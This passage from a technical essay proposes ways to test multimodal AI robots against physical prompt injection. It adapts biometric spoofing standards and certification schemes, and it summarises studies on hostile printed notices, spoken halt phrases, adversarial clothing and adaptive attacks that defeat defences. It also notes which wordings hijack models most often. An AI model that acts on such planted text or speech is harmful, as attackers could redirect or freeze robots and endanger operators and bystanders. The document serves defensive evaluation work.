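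Many of the attacker's plans failed because an object was out of reach or the robot lacked a necessary action, not because a defence stopped them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the robots completed only 25% to 69% of ordinary tasks, depending on the simulator. A more capable robot would probably carry out more of the attacker's plans too, so a hijack rate that is low because of limited ability may rise as robots improve. In the kitchen experiment, hardly any attacks failed at this stage. On average, the share of hostile steps the robot attempted was only two percentage points higher than the share it completed.

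Both teams inserted text directly, without a camera, so a physical test needs one more stage:

hijack rate = share read × share of those adopted × share of those carried out

If a robot with DeepSeek-V4-Pro can read a sign in 60% of trials and the later stages match the results above, the hijack rate would be 0.60 × 0.991 × 0.462, or about 27%. Unlike the multiplication in the t-DCF, this one does not assume that the stages are independent, because each rate counts only trials that passed the previous stage. A better camera could make the robot easier to hijack by letting it read the sign in more trials.

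### The worst family as the headline

The reasoning behind the worst-species rule also applies to spoken attacks on robots, because an attacker who knows which phrase works best can choose it. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted 15 short safety warnings and orders to stop into the audio transcripts of a simulated home robot. They tested four models with seven system prompts. Across all conditions, the phrases halted the robot in 12% of trials on average, but the rate ranged from 1.7% for the least effective phrase to 33.9% for the most effective.

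A laboratory has to find the worst family separately for each system. A frightened plea to stop worked in 7.8% of trials overall but in 97.9% of those against Gemini-3-Flash. A laboratory that tested only the phrases with the highest overall success rates could miss that plea.

The definition of a family must also include the attacker's goal, which the definition of a biometric species does not need. When Nagaraja and colleagues put three styles of hostile text into the robot's observations, the robot completed 63% of the steps towards breaking two objects but 15% of the steps in the microwave sequence. Pooling the results for the two goals would hide this difference.

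Combinations of attacks also need their own families. Steinberg and Gal found that Qwen3-VL halted in 46% of trials when it received the same phrase twice and in 90% when it received two different phrases. They suggest that the model treated two different warnings as independent evidence of danger. Testing each phrase alone would not have revealed this difference.

The maximum tends to overstate the worst family's true rate when there are few trials, as there usually are with real robots. Suppose a laboratory tests ten families ten times each, and every family has a true hijack rate of 10%. There is about a 52% chance that at least one family will succeed three or more times, giving a worst-family rate of at least 30%. As in the two-phase fingerprint test, the laboratory should retest the apparent worst family and report only the results of the new trials.

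### The harm to ordinary use

A system can avoid every hijack by ignoring all text and speech in its surroundings, so the hijack rate needs a paired measure:

missed-request rate = legitimate requests wrongly ignored / legitimate requests the system should act on

"Requests" here includes any sign or label that the system needs for its task. Advertisements do not belong in the denominator, because ignoring one is not an error.

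The choice of honest scenes can decide the result. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, propose a defence against misleading labels. It replaces text that might influence the answer with irrelevant words, in two different ways, and asks the model about both edited images. If the answers agree, it adopts that answer, and otherwise it keeps the model's original one. The researchers measured the harm in three ways:

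- On images with misleading labels, the defence made 0.8% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers wrong.
- On clean images where the question did not depend on text, it caused no loss of accuracy in any of three models.
- On clean images where the model had to read text to answer, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80% of its original score.

Only the last result comes close to a missed-request rate. A simpler version with one edited image had almost the same harm rate on attacked images, 0.94%, but kept only 40% of the score on reading tasks. A tester who reported only the harm rate would have missed this large difference.

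Honest scenes should also resemble the attacks in everything except their legitimacy. Otherwise a system could score well by rejecting text in a particular typeface or position. Researchers who test software agents already build such comparisons. *WAInjectBench* (2025) takes harmless text from the same categories as its hostile text, including user comments, emails and parts of web pages. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) goes further by putting harmless content in an attack's usual formatting and removing that formatting from real attacks. Liu and colleagues use harmless control text of the same length and style as the attack. For signs, the equivalent would be a legitimate notice on the same board, in the same typeface and at the same height.

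### Three invented robots

Suppose a laboratory tests three delivery robots. The first ignores all text in its surroundings, the second obeys all text it can read, and the third filters out text that seems suspicious. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Robot | Worst-family hijack rate | Missed-request rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all text | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Obeys all text | 90% | 2% | 92 |
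| Filters text | 15% | 12% | 27 |

The robot that cannot read a "road closed" sign scores best on hijack rate alone, and the one that anybody can redirect scores best on missed-request rate alone. The filtering robot has the lowest sum of the two rates, which makes it the best compromise.

A robot that cannot distinguish hostile from legitimate text obeys both kinds with the same probability, q. If it always succeeds in doing what it decides to do, its hijack rate is q and its missed-request rate is 1 − q, so the sum is 100% for any q. The first two robots are therefore at or near the level of no discrimination, while the third clearly separates the two kinds of text.

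But the sum, like RIAPAR, weights both errors equally. The table instead assumes that a hijack does 100 times as much harm as a missed sign and that every attacker uses the worst family. It shows the total harm per 1,000 signs, counting a missed sign as 1.

| Hostile signs per 1,000 | Ignores all text | Obeys all text | Filters text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 110 | 135 |
| 10 | 990 | 920 | 269 |

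The robot that obeys everything has the smallest loss until more than about one sign in 750 is hostile. Above that rate, the filtering robot is the better choice. But attacks may become more common once people learn that the other robot obeys everything.

Cost weighting has a clearer advantage when attacks differ in severity. Suppose the family that hijacks the third robot in 15% of trials makes it leave a parcel at the wrong door, while another sends it into traffic in 3%. The worst-family rate is 15%, although the other family is far more dangerous. Biometric testers face this problem less often because every successful impostor gains the same access. In AI security, *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes proposals to score how severe a violation is as well as whether the attack succeeded.

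A cost function would give more weight to the traffic attack, but someone would have to decide how many lost parcels equal one injury. Setting that number too low could hide the danger. A simpler solution is to group the families by type of harm and report the worst rate in each group, here 15% for lost property and 3% for danger to people. This still reports the worst case, and it requires no cost weights or attack frequencies. An operator that knows its own costs can still calculate a weighted total from the separate rates.

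### Refusing and halting

Suppose also that a quarter of the third robot's attack trials, in every family, end with the robot standing still. In the worst family, it then obeys the attacker in 15% of trials, halts in 25% and continues its work in 60%. Depending on how the laboratory treats the halts, it could report three different rates:

- 15% if a halt counts as a failed attack
- 20% if the laboratory leaves out the halted trials, since 15/75 is 20%
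- 40% if a halt counts as a success

With the missed-request rate of 12%, the sum would be 27, 32 or 52.

Whether a halt counts as a successful attack depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who tries to redirect a parcel gains little if the robot stops, but a competitor who wants to disrupt deliveries has succeeded. The laboratory should therefore keep halted trials in the denominator, report the halt rate separately, and count halts as successes only in attack families meant to stop the system. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes one such attack, in which images make robots persistently unresponsive to later commands. According to a survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), these images froze three robot models in an average of 76.2% of cases.

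ISO/IEC considers non-response to attacks potentially good for the designer. At a login screen it is usually harmless, because a genuine user who gets no response can try again or type a password. A vehicle that stops in a traffic lane has no such fallback. According to the latency survey, a robot that stalls or acts late can collide with something or drop its load. The same robot arm may be safe to stop when empty but not when holding a pan of hot oil, so the evaluator should state in advance, for each task, whether halting is safe.

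The time limit also depends on the task. Five seconds may be reasonable for a fingerprint reader, but a delivery robot moving at two metres per second travels ten metres in that time. Han and colleagues count a slowdown as successful when the response time exceeds 1.5, 2, 5 or 10 times normal. These ratios help compare models, but a safety test needs a limit in seconds, based on how soon the robot must react.

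A tester who counts only outright stops may wrongly conclude that a defence works. One of the system prompts that Steinberg and Gal tested told the model to treat all audio as unreliable. With this prompt and the five most effective phrases, Qwen3-VL stopped outright in only 10% of trials, but in 98% it responded in a way that didn't advance its task, usually by acknowledging the warning instead of continuing to work.

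The 98% figure is also a reason to measure the halt rate separately on scenes without an attack. Qwen3-VL often gave such responses in those scenes too, and the paper attributes only 31.5 percentage points of the 98% to the attack. The exact increase is uncertain because the paper's figures for scenes without an attack are inconsistent.

The evaluator can also record how long each halt lasts and whether the system recovers without help, since a ten-second halt should not count the same as one that lasts until a technician arrives. In the kitchen experiment, the robot always returned to its task after acting on a false contamination notice, but it did so in only 20% of cases after text that imitated a system override.

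### What makes a scene honest?

An impostor's silicone copy of someone else's finger is an attack instrument at any fingerprint reader, but whether a sign that reads "Deliveries to the rear entrance" is hostile depends on whether the building manager or a thief put it up. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* defines an injection as text that asks an agent to do something its user did not request. It notes that ordinary tool outputs are full of such text, so it reports false alarms on that text separately.

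That definition is too broad for a robot in a public place. No user asks a robot to avoid a wet floor, but it should obey a wet-floor sign. Ling and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to identify landmarks to guide people through a shopping mall. Wording is also an unreliable test. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for building tests of software agents, includes cases in which an agent can recognise text as coming from outside and still act on a malicious detail in it. It recommends checking the requested action and its details as well as looking for suspicious instructions.

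An evaluator can do this by listing, before the test, who may direct the system and about what. For a delivery robot, a building manager might be allowed to use a sign to choose the entrance but not the recipient, and anyone nearby might be allowed to tell the robot to stop. The evaluator then classifies each test sign by its author and request, not its wording. Biometric definitions of honest use follow the same principle, though the list for a robot will be much longer and easier to dispute.

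Such a list does not help if the system cannot determine who wrote the sign. Biometrics has a similar problem when an attacker forces a victim to use their real finger. Attacks whose inputs are identical to genuine ones are unusual for fingerprint readers but central for a robot that responds to spoken warnings. Any change that makes the robot ignore more of these attacks also makes it ignore more genuine requests.

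The results for the prompt to distrust audio fit this reasoning. Averaged over the four models and the five most effective phrases, it reduced outright stops to 12%, from 68% with a prompt to trust audio. But the models' measured response to genuine hazards fell below 7% in every case. The experiment used text transcripts and a simulated robot, so real voices might have given the models more information.

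Evaluators should report such families separately, because the rates reflect which risk the designer chose to accept, not how well the system detects attacks. They should also give the system the same evidence about a message's source that it would have in use. The scene can also provide evidence. A false warning of a liquid spill, which a camera can check, stopped the simulated robot in 2.4% of trials, compared with 10.9% for a false warning of an overheating motor.

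Labels that identify the speaker are less dependable. When Steinberg and Gal marked the operator's speech as verified and the attacker's as unknown, the attack success rate against InternVL3.5 fell from 11.8% to 4.9%. The rate hardly changed against GPT-5-Nano, and it rose by about two percentage points against Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL.

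## Which test procedures should carry over?

Most of the biometric procedures can also carry over, but they need more changes than the error rates do. A printed sign costs far less than a silicone finger and is much easier to vary, so testers and attackers can both afford many more instruments.

### What counts as one species?

ISO/IEC defines a species by its production method, which is enough for fake fingers because they nearly all serve the same purpose. For a multimodal model, the definition needs three parts:

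- The carrier is the thing that reaches the sensor, such as a paper notice or a loudspeaker.
- The goal is the action the attacker wants from the system.
- The production method is the software or written brief that the makers follow, including the language they write in.

Differences in exact wording, typeface, distance and lighting count as variation within a species of attack. Exact wording is like the ridges on a fake finger, which differ from victim to victim even when the recipe is the same. Distance and lighting are like the way a tester presses the fake finger on the reader.

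In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They photographed the table from above and asked three models from 2024 and 2025 which item to pick and where to put it. They ran 1,800 trials per model, using 20 hostile notes, three table layouts, three versions of the user's command and ten repeats of each combination. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the choice the attacker wanted most often, in 29.4% of its trials, followed by GPT-4o at 27.0%. Qwen3-VL-32B did so only 5.0% of the time.

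Layout made little difference, but wording made a large one. Five notes that resembled ordinary workplace labels never worked on any model. Five others that claimed authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command.

Under the definition above, these two groups are separate species because their makers would follow different briefs. But results also varied within a group. One notice that claimed authority worked in 86% of trials on GPT-4o and 2% on Qwen3-VL, while another averaged 80% across the three models. The average for a broad species is still more useful than treating each wording as its own species, because it estimates how well the next notice written to the same brief would work. If each wording were a species, an attacker could leave the tested set by changing a word. The laboratory should also report the result for the most effective notice,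 since a persistent attacker would look for it.

Each instrument should belong to only one species, or the laboratory will count some results twice. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) similarly assigns each text attack to one class according to its dominant mechanism. The definition of a species should not include how much the attacker knows about the model, because someone with that knowledge and someone without it could produce the same sign. Jain and colleagues classify attacks by goal and likewise treat the attacker's knowledge as a separate dimension.

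Distance and lighting still need a plan, even though they do not define a species. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, describe where a fixed patch works by its operational envelope:

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is one viewing condition, such as a combination of distance and angle, and Θ is the set of all conditions considered. S(θ) is 1 if the patch fools the model under that condition and 0 if it doesn't. Patches that worked from the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of conditions. An evaluator should therefore choose Θ before the test, based on where the system's camera will normally be, and sample conditions from all of Θ.

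### Are printed instruments necessary?

Many researchers add signs to images by computer instead of printing them, and synthetic labels have about the same average effect as handwritten ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which presents the first common benchmark for 11 defences against patches, leaves printed attacks to future work.

Yuan and Zhang checked two kinds of simulation against photographs of real patches in seven scenes. The first put the patch into a three-dimensional model of each scene, built from photographs, and produced success rates that showed 99.30% agreement with those from the real patches. The second pasted the patch onto flat images, and agreement was 93.54%. But from close up and at an oblique angle, the flat version could predict frequent success where the real patch almost never worked.

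The better simulation still requires real photographs, which Yuan and Zhang used to build the scenes and calibrate the results. They restricted it to flat patches in mostly static scenes. Simulations that skip the camera are further from reality. Nagaraja and colleagues inserted hostile text directly into a robot's observations, and they describe their success rates as an upper bound because errors in reading a real sign would lower them.

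Synthetic instruments are good enough for searching through hundreds of candidates and for estimating averages. Testers should judge a product using printed signs and sounds played over the air, because an attacker needs only one instrument that works, and a synthetic copy does not reliably predict how any particular instrument will perform. As a compromise, Samarakoon and colleagues printed their notes but photographed each one only once per layout, so 63 photographs were enough for all 5,670 trials, including those with a harmless note. This method captures the effects of printing and the camera, but not those of a robot approaching the note. Repeating a trial with the same photograph shows only how consistently the model answers.

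### Checking the instruments

Biometric laboratories check that a fake is a good enough copy before they credit the detector when the fake fails. Signs and sounds need two such checks. A separate program should be able to read the text or transcribe the speech from the nearest position in the test, and the sign or sound should work on the same system with its defence switched off.

The second check would have changed the results for the sorting robot. When Samarakoon and colleagues masked all text in the photographs, the attack success rate fell to 0% for every model. The five notes that resembled labels had never worked without masking either, so their failure is not evidence about the defence. Excluding them raises GPT-4o's undefended rate from 27% to 36% and makes the drop to 0% a somewhat stronger result. The five notes still belong in a test of the undefended model, where their failure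 is a finding about that attack species.

A test also needs harmless instruments, because a new object in the scene could affect the system even if it carries no attack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which criticises physical tests as often unsystematic, uses a blank screen and a screen of random noise for comparison. Samarakoon and colleagues used a note that wished the reader a nice day, and it never led to the attacker's choice.

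ISO/IEC requires reports to describe how the laboratory made its artefacts, how consistently it could do so, and whether it changed the process during the evaluation. Reports must also state how many times each artefact was presented, because some wear out. These rules can carry over unchanged. The count still matters for printed attacks because paper, though it lasts longer than gelatine, fades, curls and gets dirty.

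### Makers and presenters

Biometric tests distinguish the person who makes a fake from the person who presents it. When the attack is a notice, the presenter hardly matters if the test plan specifies where to hang it. The presenter matters more when someone wears the item used in the attack. For example, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) averaged its physical results over two people. The source in a biometric test is the person whose trait the fake copies. Attacks on multimodal AI have an equivalent only when they imitate a particular person, such as by copying a supervisor's voice.

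Who makes the attack matters more here than in biometrics, because writing a persuasive sign takes ideas as well as craft. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, mostly through text in emails, files and web pages. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The paper identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios each. In four of these groups, including the largest, every attack came from a single person.

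A laboratory that relies on one person to make its attacks could miss whole families of them. It should use several makers who did not help to develop the system, and report how many there were and how experienced they were. Each maker should produce several instruments of every species. Otherwise, a difference between two species might only reflect a difference between their makers.

### Grading the attacker's effort

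Some factors in the biometric attack potential scale need new definitions for attacks on multimodal models, and three factors should be added: the number of queries, the time in view and the reaction of bystanders. The table gives a simple proposed version of the scale. The points are illustrative, and laboratories would need to calibrate them on attacks whose real difficulty they know.

| Factor | 0 points | 2 points | 5 points |
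|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and working time | Anyone, within a day | Trained person, within a month | Specialist, over a month |
| Knowledge of the model | Public information | Its version and instructions | Its parameters |
| Queries to the model or a copy | Up to 10 | Up to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Equipment | Pen or office printer | Print shop or loudspeaker | Specialised device |
| Access to the place | Open to the public | Staff and visitors only | Restricted area |
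| Time in view | Seconds | Minutes | Hours |
| Bystanders | Would not notice | Would notice but leave it | Would remove it |

Queries need their own row because software that tries thousands of variants can replace much of an attacker's skill. Time in view is how long the instrument must stay in place to work. An unreliable sign must stay up longer because the system has to move past it more times before the attack succeeds, so this factor partly replaces the success rate in the biometric scheme. A laboratory can estimate how bystanders would react by asking people who do not know about the test what they noticed.

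As in biometrics, evaluators should score devising an attack separately from carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues computed a pattern that hides its wearer from software that detects people, and included several defended versions of the software in the computation. They printed the pattern on cloth and had a shirt and trousers made from it. Once the clothes are made, carrying out the attack only requires wearing them. In physical tests, they hid the wearer in 96% of images against the undefended software and in more than 64% against each of nine defended versions.

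The next table compares these clothes, worn in a public street, with a plain notice in a warehouse. It assumes that the pattern took a specialist over a month to make, and that both attacks need a few minutes in view and would attract some attention.

| Attack | Devising | Carrying out | Total | Total for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned clothes | 17 | 6 | 23 | 6 |
| Plain printed notice | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

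The clothes get 5 points each for skill, knowledge and queries in the devising phase, and 2 for equipment. Someone who obtains the finished pattern needs only a print shop and a tailor, so on this scale copying the clothes takes no more effort than putting up the notice. A single total of 23 would hide this difference between devising the pattern and copying it. Fake fingers are harder to copy because each victim requires a new mould, whereas the same printed pattern can work for anyone who wears it.

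### Publish the attacks or withhold them?

Outsiders can check a public attack set, such as the photographs of misleading labels that Westerhoff and colleagues released. But developers can tune their systems to it and attackers can copy from it, as with the data from spoofing competitions.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, withholds its attacks for both reasons. Maple and colleagues publish the classes of attack, the scoring rules and the overall grades. They withhold the prompts and the code that generates them, but authorised auditors can request access. So far, outside checks have included one member organisation's review of the attack code, which provides modest independent scrutiny.

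The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed has more levels of access. The organisers published the test software and 95 successful attacks on an open model, none of which had worked on any closed model. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while the British and American government institutes received everything. This gives the attacks to the people who can fix the weaknesses, but outside researchers must still ask for a test on the full benchmark.

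For physical attacks, the weight of each of the two reasons for secrecy depends on the devising score. Publishing a simple notice helps attackers little, since anyone can write one, so secrecy mainly keeps the test unfamiliar to developers. Publishing a pattern that is hard to devise saves an attacker nearly all the work. A reasonable policy would be to publish the species definitions, the effort scores and the error rates, and to release simple instruments once the laboratory has stopped using them. Patterns that are hard to devise should stay with auditors and the affected developers for as long as the patterns work on systems in use. If the species were named, buyers would learn more than they did from NIST, which left most of its attack types unnamed.

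Test instruments are also hard to keep secret in physical tests, because many robots send camera images to a model on the developer's servers. After the first test, the developer may have a picture of every instrument. The laboratory should therefore assume that it can use each secret set only once per developer, unless the model runs on hardware the laboratory controls or a contract prevents the developer from keeping the images.

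Frequent renewal reduces the damage from leaks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the same competition ran in late 2025 and five more times by August 2026. A set of signs could be renewed at that pace because the makers only have to write and print new ones.

### Attackers who adapt

Secret attack sets share the main weakness of the spoofing competitions, whose attackers do not react to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences had stopped nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks, with success rates as low as 1%, but the adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time.

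Other teams have found the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some of the defences that worked best against fixed attacks failed in up to 50% of cases against adaptive ones. The 40 test cases were selected because the model was vulnerable to them, so this figure overstates the average risk. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) developed new attacks using one group of office tasks and tested them on another. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports success rates of 11% for the best existing attack and 81% for the best new one.

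These were all text attacks carried out on computers. The closest physical evidence comes from the clothes that Zhang and colleagues made. The nine defences had worked against patches of the usual size but failed against these clothes, whose pattern covered most of the body and had been optimised against defended software. By contrast, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports a defence that scored 100% on recorded videos of older patterned clothes. Those clothes were designed to fool undefended software, so the result does not show how well the defence would work against clothes designed to defeat it. The paper itself calls this test weaker but more realistic than an adaptive one.

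That realism is the best argument for fixed sets. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and do not try to measure how hard each defence is to break. Someone who wants to misdirect a warehouse robot may get only a few chances to try a sign on it, but they can practise on other models. In the competition, the 44 attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weaker models rarely worked on the most resistant ones. Limited access to the robot therefore gives little protection if its model resembles one that anybody can query.

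A fixed set of attacks is still useful for comparing products and for checking that an update has not brought back an old weakness. To judge security, however, the evaluator should also refine the most successful attacks, as in the biometric two-phase test, within a stated limit on time and queries. Readers can then see what kind of attacker the system resisted.

The evaluator must then measure the refined attacks in new trials. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, which suggests that the first successes were partly luck. Repeated tries also raised the average success rate in CAISI's tests of five hostile tasks, from 57% for a single try to 80% over 25 tries. If every try had had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost always have produced at least one success, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. A sign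 on a wall has another chance to work each time the robot passes, so the evaluator should report its success rate both per pass and over several passes.

### A test plan for a warehouse robot

The plan below is for a hypothetical robot that moves items from shelves to bins, reads labels and notices, and takes spoken orders from staff. The plan covers attacks rated at up to 12 points on the proposed scale. This limit excludes newly devised patterns, but it would include a published pattern that anyone can print, which would need to be tested as a separate species.

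| Species | Carrier | Attacker's goal | Production method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Printed notice | Item goes into the wrong bin | Makers write to a brief and use an office printer |
| 2 | Printed notice | Robot stops | Makers write to a second brief and use the same printer |
| 3 | Label on an item | Robot picks the wrong item | Makers write the name of another item by hand |
| 4 | Loudspeaker | Item goes into the wrong bin | Makers record a spoken order |

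Six makers each produce five instruments per species, making 30 per species. The laboratory presents every instrument once in each of five scenes, which differ in distance, angle, light and background noise within the robot's normal range. It uses the same number of genuine notices, labels and orders that the robot should act on, such as a notice that a bin has moved. These are on the same kinds of paper and in the same handwriting or voices as the instruments. Ten neutral instruments for each of the three carriers show how often the robot does what the attacker wants without an attack.

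In the second phase, the evaluator selects the one species that stops the robot and the most successful of the three that misdirect it. The evaluator then refines the brief for each, using up to five working days and 1,000 queries per brief. The makers produce 30 new instruments from each refined brief, and the laboratory tests them in five new scenes.

| Part of the test | Instruments | Scenes | Trials |
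|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks: 4 species × 30 | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Genuine signs, labels and orders | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Neutral controls: 3 carriers × 10 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Refined attacks: 2 species × 30 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Total | 330 | – | 1,650 |

At two minutes per trial, the test takes 55 hours of robot time. The 600 genuine trials are about enough for the Rule of 30 if the robot wrongly ignores at least 5% of legitimate requests. They also expose a robot that rejects anything resembling an attack. Maple and colleagues suspect this kind of behaviour in text models, because three of the eight they tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when they were not attacked.

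The main results are the hijack rate for refined species 1, 3 or 4, the stop rate for refined species 2, and the missed-request rate. The laboratory also lists every instrument that succeeded in at least two scenes, since biometric evaluators would treat a repeatable attack as a reason to fail the product. If none of a species' 30 instruments succeeds in any of the five scenes, the 95% upper bound on the share of such instruments that would succeed at least once is 9.5%. Signs by the same maker probably resemble each other, so the true bound is somewhat higher. For the same reason, a laboratory with money for a larger test should hire more makers before adding scenes.

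## What does a certificate attest, and could a multimodal system earn one?

A biometric certificate attests that one version of a product, at fixed settings, kept its errors within stated limits when a laboratory presented a particular set of fakes. It does not attest that nobody can fool the product. Buyers often see the certificate but not the test results, so they can easily read too much into it. The same would be true of a certificate for a robot that acts on what it sees and hears.

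### How a product earns a FIDO certificate

The FIDO Alliance runs two biometric certification programmes. One covers the biometric part of a sign-in device, such as a phone's fingerprint reader. The other covers remote face verification, in which software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. FIDO's certification policy (FIDO Alliance, 2024) sets out much the same process for both. The vendor hires a FIDO-accredited laboratory, and FIDO's staff approve the test plan. After the test, the staff review the laboratory's report and decide whether to issue a certificate.

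The vendor chooses the matching threshold but must keep it fixed throughout the test. The same threshold applies to genuine users, ordinary impostors and fakes, so a vendor cannot switch to a strict setting when the fakes arrive. The laboratory presents six species of fake that are easier to make and eight that are harder, with 150 transactions for each. The FIDO Alliance applied these pass marks in 2025:

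| Programme | Limit per species (IAPAR) | Successes allowed in 150 | Limit over all species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 | None |
| Device, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 | None |
| Remote face verification, both levels | 7% | 10 | 4%, or 84 in 2,100 |

A plus sign means the laboratory measured ordinary recognition errors with 245 subjects instead of 25. Every level also caps the share of genuine users the product may reject at 5% or 7%, so a product cannot pass by rejecting everyone.

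The overall limit for face verification fails products that are mediocre against every species of attack. A product that let through ten attacks of each species would meet the 7% limit for each one, but its total of 140 would be far above the overall limit of 84.

The limits apply to measured rates, so luck affects the result. If trials were independent, a product with a true rate of 4% for all 14 species would have only about a 57% chance of recording at most ten successful attacks for every species. FIDO therefore expects vendors to aim well below the limit. Luck can also help a weak product, since a species with a true rate of 10% would stay within the 7% limit in about 11% of tests.

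The limits also apply to single transactions, so "7%" on a certificate is not the chance that a thief with a good fake opens the phone. The laboratory switches off any cap on repeated tries, whereas a real device might allow five transactions before it asks for a PIN. If each had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would get in 30% of the time, and at 15% the figure would be 56%. The true figures are probably lower, because a fake that has failed once is likely to fail again.

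### How the pass marks changed

FIDO's original pass marks were much more lenient towards fakes. In 2018 the FIDO Alliance tested products against ten species, six easier and four harder. To pass, a product had to keep the share of attacks it accepted below 20% for five of the easier species and three of the harder ones, and below 50% for the remaining species in each group.

| Year | Limit on fakes accepted | Limit on genuine users rejected |
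|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20% for eight of ten species, 50% for the other two | 3% |
| 2020 | 7% | 5% |
| 2021 | 15% or 7%, depending on level | 5% |
| 2025 | 15% or 7% for devices; 7% and 4% overall for remote face verification | 5% or 7%, depending on level |

FIDO loosened its limit on rejected genuine users as it tightened its limits on accepted fakes. This would make sense if vendors met the stricter limits partly by setting their products to reject more attempts, though FIDO does not give this as its reason.

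The FIDO Alliance has not tightened its requirements steadily. In 2021 it added the 15% level and cut the number of people whose traits the laboratory copies from 25 to 15, but it also raised the number of harder species from six to eight. It added deepfake videos to the attacks in 2023 and introduced the programme for remote face verification in 2024.

A buyer therefore needs to know more than that a product is certified. The level and the version of the requirements also matter, and both appear on the certificate. Certificates for remote face verification expire after three years, but FIDO's list of what a device certificate must contain does not include an expiry date. When FIDO publishes new requirements, it normally stops certifying against the old ones after about six months, though products already certified under them can keep their certificates.

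### iBeta's levels are not ISO levels

Many vendors advertise results from iBeta, an American test laboratory that sells spoofing tests at numbered levels. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) gives the conditions for the first two levels, which limit how much testers may spend on materials.

| Test | Budget per species | Species | Presentations | Attacks that may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, detector only | $30 | 6 | 900 | 0% |
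| Level 1, full system | $30 | 6 | 360 | 0% |
| Level 2, detector only | $300 | 5 | 750 | 1% |
| Level 2, full system | $300 | 5 | 300 | 1% |

Level 1 typically uses photographs, paper masks and videos on a screen, while Level 2 uses silicone, latex or resin masks and animation software. A vendor must pass Level 1 before trying Level 2. In June 2025 iBeta launched Level 3, initially for faces only. iBeta says Level 3 gives testers more time to prepare, custom-made tools such as hyper-realistic masks, and favourable conditions for the attack. A product from the identity company Yoti was the first to pass, in January 2026, and several other companies were still trying, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

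The 0% limit covers fewer and mostly simpler attacks than FIDO's limits of 7% or 15%, so comparing the percentages alone overstates how strict it is. The full-system version has only 60 presentations per species. If none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the true success rate, even if every trial is independent. The 2022 table doesn't limit how often the product may reject honest users, so a detector that flagged everyone would meet the 0% limit, and buyers should ask for the rejection rate separately.

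ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how laboratories should test and what they should report, but it has no levels and no pass mark. People in the industry are therefore wrong when they describe results as "ISO Level 1" or "ISO certified", as they often do. In the overview of its own document, iBeta attributes two main levels to the standard, but in its answers to common questions it explains that ISO sets no limit that would indicate certification. The US standards institute NIST, which oversees the accreditation of American laboratories, forbids iBeta and its clients from claiming that ISO has certified a product. They may claim only that iBeta tested it in conformance with the standard.

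### What a certificate leaves out

The rates on a certificate apply only to the species in the test, and the vendor had the recipes for those species in advance. FIDO also says its test focuses on attacks that need minimal expertise, so a product can pass without being tested against an attacker who spends months on one target.

The certificate names the test environment, but FIDO does not require laboratories to test every environment in which genuine users might have more trouble, such as dim rooms, where Howard and colleagues found far more false alarms. FIDO offers an optional test of differences between age groups, genders and skin tones, but it measures only how often the product rejects genuine users, so it does not show whether fakes of some people succeed more often than fakes of others.

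Much of the evidence also stays private. The laboratory may give its report only to the vendor and FIDO, and only the vendor may pass it on. If FIDO suspends a certificate, it removes the product from its public list without announcing the suspension, so a buyer who checks the list will not learn why the product is missing.

In February 2019 Samsung announced that the ultrasonic fingerprint reader in its Galaxy S10 phone had earned the first FIDO biometric certificate. That October, the BBC and other news outlets reported that a British woman's husband could unlock her S10 with his own finger after she fitted a cheap screen protector. Samsung confirmed that the reader had mistaken patterns in some silicone protectors for the owner's fingerprint, and it released a software update. This well-known failure involved an ordinary impostor and an accessory anyone could buy, with no fake finger.

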